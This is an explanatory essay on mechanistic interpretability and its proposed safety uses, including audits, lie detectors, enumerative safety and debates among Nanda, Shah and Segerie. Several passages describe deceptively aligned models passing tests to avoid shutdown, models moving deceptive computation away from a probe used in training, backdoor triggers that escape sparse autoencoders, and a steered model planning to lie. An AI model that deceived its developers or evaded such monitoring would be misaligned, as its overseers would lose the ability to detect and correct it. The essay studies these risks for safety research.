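# Theories of Impact for Mechanistic Interpretability: The Dispute and the Turn to Modest Aims

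## Mechanistic interpretability and what a theory of impact claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but the training itself produces the method the network uses to solve a problem. That method is encoded in billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can simply read it off them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines people as understanding a network's decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

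Worry about advanced AI drives much of the research in mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) distinguish the field from other research on explaining AI systems by its ambition to reverse-engineer a network completely and its strong motivation towards safety. Researchers have offered many accounts of how this work would make AI safer, and critics doubt many of them.

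### Features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, and a list of n numbers defines a point in n-dimensional space. A single number in the list is usually called a neuron.

The natural first plan, finding out what each neuron responds to, mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

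Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activations as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. To read a feature back, one projects the activations onto its direction with a dot product. Older work on word vectors lends this some support, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and provisionally use the last, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

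Features do not interfere with one another if their directions are at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a wheel, and switch the first feature on at strength 1. The activations are then the first direction itself. Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1 for the first feature and cos 120° = −0.5 for each of the other two, although neither is present. These false readings are interference. Networks commonly contain a threshold at zero, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which turns every negative number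 into zero, and here it removes the interference entirely. Trouble starts when features occur together:

| Features switched on | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are on, each reads at half its true strength, and when all three are on, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each occurs in one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together in fewer than one input in a hundred.

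Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store and recover invented features, and arrangements of this kind emerged without being designed in. In a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the result depended on sparsity. When features were common, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from this to real networks.

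### Sparse autoencoders and the part they leave out

If a language model stores its features in superposition, a researcher who records its activations has only the sums. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to undo the summing. It takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 from a large dictionary, fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how active feature i is on this input, and b is a constant offset. The autoencoder learns the dictionary and the rule for computing the fᵢ together, by minimising

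‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

on average over a great many activations. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty: it grows with the total activity, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds x from few directions, and λ sets how much that counts. Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. That people will be able to interpret the few active directions, and that the model itself uses them, is a hope that rests on the superposition hypothesis, and researchers have to check it afterwards.

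It often proves correct. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

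The reconstruction is never exact, though, and the error, x − x̂, matters because the model's later layers use x. A list of the active features describes only x̂, so whatever the model computes from the error stays unexplained. One way to measure what the reconstruction loses is to replace x with x̂ and run the rest of the model. When Bricken and colleagues did this, their dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. Templeton and colleagues used a different measure for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

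A bigger dictionary may not close the gap. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error into a part that a linear function of x predicts and a part that it does not. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at a fixed level of sparsity. It also seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn than the predictable part did. Extrapolating from existing dictionaries does not prove that some error is permanent, but the result counts against the assumption that scale alone will eliminate the error.

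The reported error can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that in some language models a few abnormally large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well however badly it reconstructs the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Handling the direction separately cut this remaining error by about a third.

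### Circuits, probes and steering vectors

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. If features correspond roughly to the variables in a program, a circuit corresponds roughly to the program itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. Given a sentence that calls for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capital cities, then raise the probability of "Austin". Texas is an intermediate step that never appears in the answer. However, the diagram of this step only approximates the model's computation because, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains, the researchers trace a "replacement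 model" in which more interpretable components approximate parts of the original.

The usual test of a circuit is to disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour persists. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that many circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers miss most of its mistakes. In one case study, a circuit matched only 14.2% of the errors, and restoring components it had left out raised the figure to 75.1%. This is awkward for safety work, since misbehaviour is what people most want explained.

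Some methods use a model's internals without taking the model apart. A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. It learns a direction w and a cut-off c from labelled examples, and classifies the property as present when w · x > c, where x is the activation vector. The researcher has to choose the right property. Bereska and Gavves describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes could not recover the board as black and white pieces, but they succeeded when researchers looked for the player's own pieces and the opponent's. A probe also establishes only a correlation, since the model may not use the information the probe detects.

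Steering goes further because the researcher intervenes, adding a direction v to a model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv, to change the model's behaviour. The direction is called a steering vector. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction has some causal role. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with directions from an autoencoder's dictionary.

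Autoencoders, circuit analysis, probes and steering vectors are white-box methods, meaning they use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Black-box methods include grading a model's answers to thousands of questions and reading the reasoning it writes before answering, since that reasoning is also an output.

### Why outward behaviour may not be enough

Black-box tests are simpler than white-box methods and work well for most faults, since a model that gives bad medical advice will give it to a tester too. People turn to white-box methods because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. Such a model has a reason to pass any test it recognises as a test, because its developers might retrain it or switch it off if it failed.

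Put in terms of probability, the odds that a model is deceptive, after it passes a test, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | sound)

If both kinds of model would pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes don't change the odds. Testers can disguise their tests, which helps as long as the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

Two models that give the same answers may still differ inside. A deceptive model presumably has to represent its hidden goal, or at least the difference between a test and real use, and a white-box method might find that representation. This is only a reason to look. Templeton and colleagues did find features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they cautioned against reading much into them because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying differ.

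### What a theory of impact has to contain

A theory of impact is an account of the steps by which a line of research would reduce the risk from advanced AI. A complete one includes a research result, a use for it, an actor who would use it that way, and a risk that would fall as a consequence. For a lie detector for AI models, the result is a direction in the activations that is active whenever a model asserts something it represents as false. The use is to raise an alarm during pre-release tests. The actor is a safety team at the developer with the authority to hold the model back, and the risk is that a deceptive model comes into wide use.

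Any one of these steps can fail on its own. The direction may be reliable on today's models but useless on a more capable one. The alarm may go off so often that the staff ignore it, or a company racing its competitors may release the model anyway. The theory requires all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. If each step holds with probability 0.7, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 0.24.

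Published accounts focus mostly on the results of interpretability research and their uses. Sharkey and colleagues list five goals: monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, improving their training and performance, and extracting knowledge from them. They treat the question of who would act on this work separately, and describe turning technical progress into policy as an open problem. Other accounts range from a long list of theories of impact by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to the single bold idea of enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

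People who defend mechanistic interpretability may be claiming that it could help, that it helps more than a simpler method would, or that it is the best use of an additional researcher's time. They often don't distinguish these claims, although each needs different evidence.

If a lie detector built from a sparse autoencoder catches 80 of 100 lies, that shows interpretability could help. But if a linear probe, which is much quicker to train, catches 85 with the same number of false alarms, the autoencoder does not beat the simpler baseline, and the safety team does not need it. Whether this result counts against interpretability as a whole depends partly on how the field is defined, because a probe is also a white-box method, and Sharkey and colleagues include probes in their review of the field.

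If the autoencoder caught 95, it would beat the baseline. Whether the next person to enter AI safety should work on autoencoders would still depend on how many people already do, how much one more would add, and what that person could achieve elsewhere, for instance by limiting what an untrustworthy model can do. No benchmark measures these things. Someone could also hold that interpretability loses to its baselines today but that the next researcher should still work on it, because it will become useful with later models whose outward behaviour nobody can trust.

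## The view that interpretability can help in many ways

Some defenders of interpretability hold that understanding networks could reduce risk in many ways, and that researchers need not know in advance which of them will work. The usual reference for this pluralist view is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which collects the arguments he had heard for why the work would reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours and called it "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts".

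Nanda says his list has 19 arguments, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie counts 20 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the best-known critique of the list. Nanda probably added one after the first version, since the ratings he reports cover only the first 19.

### Olah's four routes

Nanda took several entries from Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger, another safety researcher, wrote up Olah's opinions after long exchanges with him, and warned that the write-up was his own interpretation of them.

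Olah saw four ways interpretability could help, which Hubinger lists in Olah's order of importance. Developers could audit a model before releasing it. They could design models from an understanding of why they work, instead of mostly by trial and error as they do today. They could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Finally, they could use a model as a microscope, studying what it has learned about the world without letting it act.

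All four reappear in Nanda's list, though deliberate design appears mainly as a hope about the culture of the field. He adds forecasting, regulation and trust between developers. He also lists deception separately, whereas Hubinger describes the audit as useful as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

### The entries by mechanism

Nanda admits that he did not think hard about his categories and that some overlap. Sorted by how each is supposed to work, with its place in an informal rating by a small discussion group, the entries are:

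| How the work would help | Nanda's entries, with their place in the rating |
|---|---|
| Checking a finished model | Auditing for deception (2), auditing (3), using trusted AIs to interpret stronger ones (9) |
| Changing training | Informed oversight (5), intervening on training (6), improving human feedback (8), auditing a training run (10), interpretability tools in the loss function (13), eliciting latent knowledge (unrated) |
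| Multiplying other alignment research | Richer data for that research (1), evidence for or against threat models (4) |
| Forecasting | Predicting future systems (7), forecasting discontinuities (11) |
| Coordination and regulation | Norms for companies (12), regulation (18), trust between developers (19) |
| Changing the field's culture | Better understanding of failures (14), more visible ignorance (16) |
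| Extracting knowledge | Microscope AI (17) |
| No mechanism given | Doubt that a theory of impact is needed (15) |

One proposed use is the audit, in which a developer examines a trained model's internals before release, looking for signs that it has learned something other than what the developer wanted. If it has, the developer discards it and trains another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, a golf term for a second shot taken without penalty. Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to identify the alteration from the internals, without looking at the network's errors.

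*How interpretability can be impactful* (2022) goes through many of Nanda's entries and works out what each requires of the tools. It describes the audit as taking few resources to run but demanding a lot of the tools. They have to cover the whole model, because the fault could be anywhere, and they have to be almost perfectly reliable if some models hide their faults.

Suppose, for example, that one training run in ten produces a sound model, that sound models always pass the audit, and that the audit catches 90% of deceptive ones. Out of 100 runs, 10 sound models and 9 deceptive ones pass. A developer who keeps training until a model passes will release a deceptive one almost half the time. If nine runs in ten produced sound models, the same audit would pass only one deceptive model for every 90 sound ones. How much an audit is worth therefore depends on how often training produces deceptive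 models, which nobody knows.

Nanda thinks auditing a model only for deception is easier because the auditor doesn't need to understand everything else. He finds it plausible that looking at random parts of the model and identifying their features and circuits would be enough, and he suggests this approach in case interpretability turns out to be harder than he hopes.

One proposed use of interpretability in training is to improve human feedback. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who sees only the answer would give full marks to a model that names the right illness because the patient hinted at it. If the rater could also see that the model relied on the hint, they could mark the answer down, and training would favour models that reach correct answers for good reasons. Informed oversight extends this to schemes in which people and an AI system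 together supervise the next, stronger system and inspect it at each step.

Intervening on training and auditing a training run both depend on timing. A model that becomes deceptive will probably go through a period when it is too clumsy to hide its deception, and a developer who looks then can correct the model or stop the run before spending more money. *How interpretability can be impactful* suggests a way to check less often. A model must stop being myopic (caring only about the immediate task) before it can be deceptive. If that change always precedes deception by some minimum number of training steps, developers only have to check for it at intervals of that length.

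The unrated entry concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Researchers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the model knows, using answers that people have checked. The reporter might learn to read off the model's knowledge, or it might learn to say what a person looking at the same evidence would believe. Both methods do equally well wherever people's beliefs are right. Nanda credits Tao Lin with the idea of penalising reporters whose behaviour takes a long explanation, on the grounds that reading off a fact takes fewer steps than reading it off and then doing something else with it. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a reporter that imitates people may never use the model's own representation of the fact, so its explanation might not be longer.

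Interpretability could also speed up other alignment research, the work of making models pursue what their developers intend. A researcher who sees only that a model gave a misaligned answer knows that something in the training failed. If the researcher could also find out whether the model lacked a fact, misread the request or deferred to the user's opinion, they would know what to change next. Each experiment would then yield more information. Interpretability could also provide evidence about threat models, the accounts of how AI could go wrong. If researchers found a real model whose learned goal differed from the one its developers trained it on, sceptics would be easier to convince, and a slowdown would be easier to arrange if alignment proved very hard.

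According to the forecasting entries, interpretability could produce something like scientific laws. Researchers would identify a mechanism in today's models, learn how it changes as models grow, and extrapolate. Nanda's example is induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They appear rather suddenly, which suggests that models may gain capabilities quickly during training.

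Audits that use interpretability could also help developers coordinate. Two companies might each prefer to take more care but fear that the other will cut corners and get ahead. If they could inspect each other's models, they could check whether that fear was justified instead of acting on it. Regulators could write stricter rules about how aligned a model must be once somebody had a way to check.

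Olah illustrates a change of culture with bridge-building. People who had only seen bridges built by piling up wood might see no reason to worry about building bigger ones. Once they had watched someone analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when an analysis was missing. In the same way, partial success at understanding networks might make people alarmed by how much they still don't understand.

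Microscope AI is the most radical proposal, because it would avoid deploying agents. Developers would train a model purely to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and leave people to act on the findings. Hubinger reports Olah's comparison with Google Translate, which gives users translations, while a microscope would give them access to the linguistic knowledge inside the model. Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, and places his hopes mainly in his other routes.

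### The informal rating

Nanda asked the members of his discussion group to score each entry out of ten. Richer data for other alignment research came first, auditing for deception second and auditing third. Auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and warned readers not to take them seriously or expect the participants to stand by them.

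The group's favourite route, speeding up alignment research, is indirect. It makes nobody safer unless that research succeeds, so interpretability's value here depends on other people's work. The group ranked trust between developers last, but a reader who later scored the entries independently was much more interested in that route, which shows how much a ranking like this depends on who takes part.

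### Auditing a model or training against the tool

The substantive disagreement that most interested Nanda was over when to use interpretability tools. He was keen on using them to audit trained models and doubted that they would keep working if used in training. Others in the group held the opposite view.

Nanda is confident in audits because ordinary training responds to a model's outputs and gives the model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model could therefore learn to lie flawlessly in its outputs without ever being under pressure to disguise its internals. Nanda writes that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss.

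The other side pointed out that a model might not have to think deceptively while being inspected. It could do its deceptive reasoning on rare occasions, store the conclusions, and later follow them without reconsidering, so most inspections would find nothing deceptive. One reader of the post thought Nanda had the analogy backwards, since a very capable model inspected by humans is more like an adult whose mind is being read by five-year-olds. The analogy supports Nanda's view only while the inspectors are more sophisticated than the model.

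Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to audits for a different reason, in an argument Segerie later quoted. If the audit finds that the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, its developer holds it back, and some less careful developer makes the same mistake and releases the result. Shah argued that an audit makes a difference only if three things are true: people were uncertain about the danger, the tools produced evidence that convinced most of them, and the time gained was enough to matter. For the tools to make a difference in training, it only has to be true that training without them would have led to deception and that using them removes it.

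Shah added that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. Three conditions that each hold with probability 0.8 are more likely to all hold than two at 0.6 (0.51 against 0.36). He also thought that developers could do both, using one tool during training and a different one for an audit at the end, though he would choose training if he had to pick only one use.

In reply, another reader described how audits might still succeed. The tools might spread to every major developer. A developer with a long lead might have time to try again after a failed audit, or might warn the others that a particular way of training keeps producing unsafe models, and they might listen. Shah agreed, and in March 2023 he amended his original comment to say that it undersold audits, since competitors who know that a company audits its models deeply have less reason to fear a reckless release,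 and so less reason to race. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out, but they weaken his argument considerably, because even an audit that every model passes could do some good.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, questioned whether a failed audit gives developers a second shot, since the next model they train will probably fail for the same reason unless they understand what went wrong. On this view, audits suit developers who are already good at alignment and want quality control.

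The case against putting the tools into training turns on what happens to them there. Take a linear probe for deception, with direction w and cut-off c. A developer who wanted to train deception away could add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + μ · max(0, w · x − c)

where μ sets the size of the penalty. Training can reduce this penalty by removing the deceptive computation, or by moving it to a direction that w does not read. Nothing in the formula favours removal. If the computation moves, the developer still has a deceptive model and has also lost the instrument that would have revealed it. Olah and his coauthors had seen the danger before Hubinger wrote. In a passage that Hubinger quotes, they recommended feedback on a model's decision process but warned that it "may lead to the model fooling us".

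In the ambitious version of Nanda's entry on tools in the loss function, the tool is too good for training to exploit. In the modest version, the model could learn to exploit the tool, but honesty is easier to learn, so training tends to produce honest models. Those in his group who favoured such training added that a model has to go through unsophisticated deception before it reaches the sophisticated kind. A tool that catches only clumsy deceivers might therefore keep training from producing either kind.

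Later defenders of research on such training similarly argue that training generally takes the easiest path, so a tool only has to be harder to evade than honest behaviour is to learn. They add that if the probe stays fixed, researchers may be able to train a fresh one afterwards that works, whereas retraining the probe every hundred steps puts the model under pressure to become unreadable to any probe. Shah's proposal to hold one tool back for the final audit depends on how much training against the other tools damages it, which is an empirical question.

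### Whether the work needs a theory of impact

In one entry, Nanda asks whether researchers need a theory of impact at all, and in what world understanding black-box systems would not be helpful. He gives no mechanism by which it would help, and labels the entry "epistemic learned helplessness", a phrase for refusing to be persuaded by clever arguments that one can't evaluate.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, defended this attitude more seriously in his reply to Segerie. He argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities people can hardly imagine beforehand, and that nobody could have listed the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and that this was reason enough to pursue it, although he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

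One answer to Nanda's question is that understanding would not help if it made AI more capable faster than it made AI safer, a worry that several readers of the list raised. Olah concedes that his work probably speeds up capabilities. He expects the harms and benefits to come together, though he presents this as a bet. If designing models from understanding beats automated search for good designs, capabilities would accelerate, but the whole field would also have moved towards understanding its systems. If it doesn't, that acceleration would not happen, and audits would still be useful.

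The entry also sets a very low standard, since it claims only that understanding could help. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They argue that the field lacks suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and that researchers should judge an insight by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

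### The case for several routes

After Segerie's critique, Nanda thought the main point of the list, that interpretability can help in many ways, basically stood. He went back and forth on how often researchers should think about theories of impact, as opposed to doing good science and pursuing easy, useful results. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to reasoning backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

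Nanda largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies to Segerie. In his reply, Shah describes the interpretability work at Google DeepMind as mainly a bet on creating new abilities that later alignment techniques can use. For instance, if researchers could automatically verify what topics a model is considering, AI systems debating each other could criticise one another's reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah doesn't try to derive today's projects from such uses, because he finds it very hard to predict which abilities years of further work will produce. Nanda has since become more selective about his own team's work, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's turn to measurable tasks on today's models.

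*Impact stories for model internals* (2023) turned the longlist into an exercise for a workshop of AI researchers. It has eleven stories, some of them new, such as checking whether a model produced an answer by its normal mechanism and flagging the answer for inspection if it did not. Participants picked the stories that excited them and discussed what success and failure would look like. For each story, the write-up poses three questions:

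- How much human understanding does it need?
- How rigorous or complete does the analysis have to be?
- Are the model's internals essential, or would other methods do?

Finding a dangerous capability is valuable even if the method is crude, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was extremely thorough.

Three people who gave feedback before the workshop each named a different favourite: scientific understanding, editing models and auditing. At the session, participants were most interested in auditing, making models unlearn things, detecting abnormal mechanisms, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. They had chosen to attend, so they are not a representative sample of the field, but their disagreement is some evidence that the pluralism reflects real differences in what motivates researchers.

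Having many routes to impact helps less when the routes tend to fail together. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41%. Now suppose that all five need, for example, tools that can read a frontier model reliably. If there is a 30% chance of getting those tools, and each route then has an independent one in three chance of working, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 26%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 10%.

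Many of the entries on Nanda's list require tools that catch most of what matters. Without such tools, a company can't audit its models, trust a rival's or satisfy a strict regulator. Cruder tools could still produce a convincing example of a model with the wrong goal, or help a researcher find out why an experiment failed. Routes like these offer the most protection because they can succeed even if reliable audits never become possible.

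## The view that full understanding could certify a model safe

Enumerative safety is the most demanding of these routes because it aims to prove that a model has no dangerous features. Its supporters hope to list every feature, check each one, and so rule out deception even on untested inputs. A developer could then certify that a model is safe, whereas today it can only report that its tests found no problems.

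### Where the idea comes from

Elhage and colleagues described the plan near the end of "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022). They wanted good reason to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and the most promising way they could see to get it was to list all of the model's features. A researcher with a complete list could make claims about the whole model. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

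Superposition, in which a model's features overlap across neurons, makes it hard to list all the features. Without it, each feature could have its own neuron, and the list of neurons would be the list of features. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do, or combine the two. Training without superposition is easy in a toy model, where a penalty on the activations is enough, but it makes the model worse at its task. The loss in performance would probably be large in a language model, which represents many features that occur less than once in a million tokens and saves a great deal of space by overlapping them.

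Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, called the plan a "north star" for his team at Anthropic but warned that it had a significant chance of not working. He does not use the phrase "enumerative safety" there, which Segerie, in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, credits to Nanda.

Olah starts from a mismatch between what machine learning measures and what safety requires. A developer who tests a model in the usual way estimates an average,

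E[loss(x)], for inputs x drawn from some distribution D

whereas a promise that the model will never lie has the form

for every input x, the model does not deliberately lie on x

A model can do very well on average and still be unsafe. Suppose it lies on one input in ten million. A test on a million random inputs would miss this about nine times in ten, but a service handling a hundred million requests a day would produce about ten lies daily.

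Nobody can check a model on every input, but Olah hopes that researchers could instead go through a complete set of its features one by one, which would cover all of its behaviour "in some sense". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. He would settle for ruling out deliberate failures, but admits that it is very unclear how to define "deliberate" formally.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

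1. A model's computation consists of features and the connections between them.
2. Researchers can find all of the features.
3. A person, or a tool that people have reason to trust, can judge whether each feature is dangerous.
4. A model with no dangerous features is safe.

Elhage and colleagues already saw that a simple search for dangerous features would not do. They expected any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that can help a novelist write a con man, for instance, needs some representation of deceit, so a certificate that required the absence of a deceit feature would fail every useful model. They suggested a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. In the novelist's assistant, the deceit feature might feed into the circuits that write a character's lines but stay out of those that determine what the model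 tells the user about its own work. The certificate would then have the form

for every deception feature f and every circuit C behind the model's own claims, f is not part of C

To check it, a researcher would need a complete account of the relevant circuits as well as the features. Segerie reads Olah's proposal as this version of enumerative safety, and thinks his own objections still apply after the move from features to circuits.

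### Computation without features

Some of what a model does may not correspond to any feature. Researchers have good evidence that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. Enumerative safety requires the much stronger claim that networks represent everything they compute with in this way, and that each direction has a meaning people can state on its own. This claim is called the strong feature hypothesis, and some researchers who train autoencoders doubt it.

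One reason for doubt is that a program can depend on variables that are not properties of its input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times, for example, has to keep count. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they would learn little about a counter this way.

In other cases there may be no variable to find. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, often chooses one move over another because it has searched many lines of play and the first move came out better overall. Its network represents some facts about a position, but the reason for this choice may exist only in the search as a whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge of this kind tacit. A system can behave as though it followed a rule that no part of it encodes. Similarly, many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal. If an AI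 system pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its features would not include the goal.

None of this shows that today's language models have tacit goals, and it would be surprising to find a chess program's search inside one. The doubt matters more for ruling out worrying behaviour, which requires all worrying things to have features, than for finding an example of it, which requires only that some do.

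Even where a model does use directions, they may not form a definite list. Segerie objects that the field still has no definition of its central concept, and the formula for the sparse autoencoder shows how this becomes a practical problem. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six directions of length 1, all at right angles: three for colours and three for shapes. Its activations for a red circle are the sum of "red" and "circle". An autoencoder could rebuild every coloured shape exactly in either of two ways:

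| Dictionary | Active for a red circle | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 entries: three colours, three shapes | "red" at 1, "circle" at 1 | 2 |
| 9 entries: one for each combination | "red circle" at √2 | about 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine entries, although the model uses six. An autoencoder with enough entries could give each training example its own. Templeton and colleagues observed features splitting in a similar way. Their dictionary of 1 million entries had one feature for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. They had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, no way to tell when they had found them all, and some doubt whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

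### How much of a model the dictionaries cover

Templeton and colleagues also measured how much their dictionaries left out. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, coverage depended on how often a concept appears in text. A dictionary had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of its features that ever activate.

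Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary ever became active, so a concept had to appear around once in 12 million tokens to get its own feature. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

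A model can also express a rare concept by combining common ones. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The dictionary then covers the concept in a sense, but an inspector who read its entries one at a time would see two harmless descriptions and miss the concept they describe together.

A safety certificate also depends on features being sensitive, meaning that they become active whenever their concept is present. Templeton and colleagues could check that a feature was specific, meaning that the concept was present whenever the feature was strongly active, but they had more trouble checking sensitivity. Specificity is enough to show that a model is doing something, but showing that it is not doing something requires sensitivity, since an inactive deception feature is reassuring only if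 deception would have activated it.

Backdoors are the hardest case for any method that learns from samples of text. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, called the trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain string of twelve random letters and digits. If the string never appears in the autoencoder's training sample, the direction the model uses to detect it may never be active there, in which case a dictionary entry for it would not lower the loss. A researcher could inspect every feature, confirm that the dictionary reconstructs the sample perfectly, and certify the model as safe. A larger dictionary would not help, because the trigger would still be missing from the sample. More text would help only by luck, because there are about 3 × 10²¹ such strings.

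A trigger might also activate a more general feature, and features sometimes generalise well beyond the text they came from. Templeton and colleagues found one that is active on both discussions of software backdoors and pictures of hidden cameras. When they raised its activity, Claude wrote a backdoor into its code. They took it as a positive sign that the method worked even though its training sample included no conversations with users, the use for which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. But a feature for the idea of a backdoor is not a detector for a particular trigger, and a model with a real backdoor need not represent it as a backdoor.

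### Judging features one at a time

Segerie's main objection in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* is that researchers could not sort a model's features into safe and dangerous ones, even if they had a full list. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or that it is good at recognising guns. He compares features to atoms, whose individual properties are a poor guide to whether the molecules they form are dangerous.

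The results from Claude 3 Sonnet support him on this point. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself, features associated with destructive AI and with consciousness became active. They cautioned that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. When they increased the activity of a feature for secrecy, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can influence behaviour, but not that it does so in ordinary use. They wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. They were less interested in the existence of such features than in when they become active, which researchers can learn only by watching a model in use.

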